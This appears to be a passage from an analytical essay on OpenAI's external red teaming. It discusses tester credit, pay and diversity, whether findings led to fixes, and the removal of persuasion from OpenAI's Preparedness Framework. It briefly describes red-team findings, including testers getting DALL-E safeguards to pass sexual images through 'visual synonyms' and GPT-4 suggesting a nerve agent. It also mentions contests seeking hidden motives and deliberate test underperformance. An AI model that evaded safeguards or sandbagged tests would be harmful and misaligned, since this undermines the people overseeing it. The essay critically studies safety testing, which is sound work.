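The credits in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card may be incomplete. Sherwood News reports that the testing firm Haize Labs took part in the red teaming of GPT-4o, and the firm's chief executive, Leonard Tang, said that OpenAI paid for its red teaming. Haize Labs is not one of the three organisations credited in the card, though its staff could be among the individuals named.

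### Control over scope and fixes

In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers found harmful or risky behaviour, and the developer never decided against releasing the model. This is weak evidence that developers ignore their testers, because a developer can fix a fault and then release. A more serious problem is that the developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues add that outside testers may be more willing than employees to recommend blocking a release, but usually have no power to block one. The researchers worked from public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

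OpenAI has linked some findings to changes. Testers of its image generator DALL-E got sexual images past the safeguards by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards, including around images suited to misinformation. OpenAI took testers' prompts on selected subjects, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used the larger set to check whether the system refused or rewrote bad requests. Ahmad and colleagues do not say whether misinformation was one of the selected subjects, so even here readers can't trace a misinformation finding to a fix.

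The accounts of GPT-4's testers offer some evidence that OpenAI acted on red teamers' findings, although they tested an earlier model and most worked in fields other than Wasserman's. For *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 testers. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent and, with plug-ins that connected it to outside sources, to find a place to make it. According to Murgia, his findings allowed OpenAI to block such answers before the public release. Lauren Kahn, who tested military uses, saw the model's responses become considerably safer over the months of testing. Many of those interviewed thought OpenAI had been rigorous.

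The testers also had worries that testing before release could not settle. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, warned that plug-ins might let a chatbot post private information or access a bank account. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, said that systems behave differently in real use, and she wanted a public register of incidents. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Aviv Ovadya, another tester, said that this kind of testing needed to go further.

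Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, are more concerned with who decides what counts as harm. They compare red teaming to the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own employees to judge which posts were harmful and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. They think AI companies could repeat this mistake, and add that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find ever get fixed. All four work for Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time backer, but say they used no internal information. They argue from the history of content moderation and present no new data on red teams.

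Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, raised similar questions about OpenAI's August 2025 public contest, which offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in two models that anyone could download. Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for opening the testing to outsiders but wanted to know how it chose which risks to fix, and whether findings led to real changes or "merely documentation". Without that information, she wrote, nobody could tell a genuine safety measure from "accountability theater".

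Weedon did not document a case in which OpenAI ignored a finding, and the contest was very different from the testing of GPT-4o. Her point about the contest's scope is more relevant to Wasserman. OpenAI wanted flaws that nobody had reported, such as hidden motives or deliberate underperformance in tests, and did not emphasise harmful misinformation. A contestant who showed that a model would write political falsehoods in Zulu might have found something important and still had little chance of a prize, because the general problem was already known.

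OpenAI's staff concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues call external red teaming one tool among several, alongside third-party assessments, standard tests and research on AI's effects. They write that it "needs to be paired with externally specified thresholds" and with accountability for the risks testers discover. Feffer and colleagues had also asked for accountability, and Ahmad and colleagues thank Feffer for his advice in their paper. Ahmad also joined Gillespie in a Data & Society discussion about who gets to define harm. The two sides agree on many of the principles, but outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI applied them to GPT-4o.

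OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure environment on its premises. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which are all relevant to the critics' complaints. However, it is for specialist organisations, and a professor who tests a model for a few hours would not have similar standing.

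### Representation and pay

According to Murgia, Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among GPT-4's testers. The group that tested GPT-4o spanned 29 countries and was almost certainly more varied, but Wasserman may still have been one of very few Africans in it. He could not have represented all of Africa's more than fifty countries, since the South Africans, Angolans and Zambians in his own surveys differed in how far they believed the same foreign narratives.

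*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that international debates on AI safety have not meaningfully included African views, and that dependence on American and Chinese companies weakens African countries' control over the technology. At the time of writing, no African country had an AI safety institute, and only 26.8% of the states in the paper's data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

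They propose an African AI Safety Institute and an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. The proposal concerns public policy rather than companies' red teams, but it would address a weakness of OpenAI's approach. An African institute could choose its own testers, study rumours that OpenAI had not considered, and publish the results. Senekal and Brokensha did this on a small scale when they questioned ChatGPT about South African conspiracy theories. But they had to use a model already on the market, and an institute would need the developer's cooperation to test one before release.

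A tester without a vote can still be useful. Gollo found that GPT-4 gave prejudiced answers about particular groups, and said that at one point it "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher with ties to Iran and the US, tested the model in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Testing only in English would have missed this. Feffer and colleagues report that in every exercise they studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

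Pakzad still found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model could show bias, so the testers had done more to inform OpenAI about the problem than to reduce it.

Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies compensate outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or credits for using a model "rather than dollars". The evidence about OpenAI mostly contradicts this. Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours' work. Sherwood News also describes OpenAI's testers as paid, though some turned the money down.

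Gillespie and colleagues make a stronger case about the people who do similar work for less recognition. They describe red teaming shifting towards outsourcing firms, often overseas, whose workers have less secure jobs and fewer legal protections. For one early project, Anthropic told several hundred untrained online workers to "make the AI behave badly". Such workers may spend whole days coaxing a model into describing violence or abuse. Content moderators who did comparable work for social media companies have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but there is little research yet on whether red teamers do too.

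A university professor can refuse a project, stop when it becomes unpleasant, and see his name in the system card. An outsourced worker may have none of these advantages, although both may type similar prompts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Their advice would cover both kinds of worker, but the list of names in the GPT-4o card shows only who received credit as a red teamer, not who else worked on the model's safety, where they lived or what they earned.

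Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking people from marginalised groups to explain their marginalisation to a company can become exploitative. This concern applies less to Wasserman, who studies disinformation professionally, than to testers a company recruits mainly because they belong to a group that the model's outputs demean.

### The end of the persuasion rating

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it rated four risks under its Preparedness Framework, including persuasion. It had said it would not release a model rated above "medium". In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires regular tracking of only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

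OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria. To qualify, a risk must now have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to measure the risk. The harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed.

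In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that only the last criterion could explain the decision. He accepted that it makes sense to leave out harms people can deal with after they begin, but argued that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it started. The "net new" test seems at least as likely an explanation, since fake experts were already promoting Russian interests in African media in 2021. But OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and cheap propaganda tailored to each reader might qualify.

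Disinformation could also be severe enough. Segun and colleagues point to Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where manipulated public opinion led people to refuse treatment or even attack health workers. An epidemic made worse by disinformation could kill thousands. But the deaths would come gradually, through many people's decisions, and it would be very hard to tell how many a chatbot had caused.

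In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Investigations of this kind later exposed "No Bell".

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release, and CyberScoop gave a similar account. The framework itself is less sweeping, because it removes the persuasion rating but includes OpenAI's promise to keep studying how persuasive its models are.

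Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Her objection is similar to the case for regional testers, because an average effect measured on American adults can conceal a much larger one elsewhere. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks less priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

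An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This view has some merit, because persuasion can do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a rating based on persuasive power alone would treat that ability as a danger.

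The change removed a formal rule under which evidence about persuasion could have blocked a release. It did not end red teaming for disinformation, which OpenAI had always run separately from the ratings. Someone in Wasserman's position probably lost little, because OpenAI had based GPT-4o's persuasion rating on its own studies of how far the model shifted opinions, and there is no sign that the testers' reports of spoken falsehoods affected it.

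OpenAI also argued that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts from a similar observation, that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact. But it concludes that red teaming should extend to the whole system, with teams that combine technical and social expertise. For "No Bell", such a team would have had to examine how newspapers check their contributors as well as what ChatGPT would write. A scholar of African journalism would have more to contribute to that work than to a test of the model alone.

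OpenAI may change its categories again. In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. By August it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It did so because its Astra model had come close to the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.
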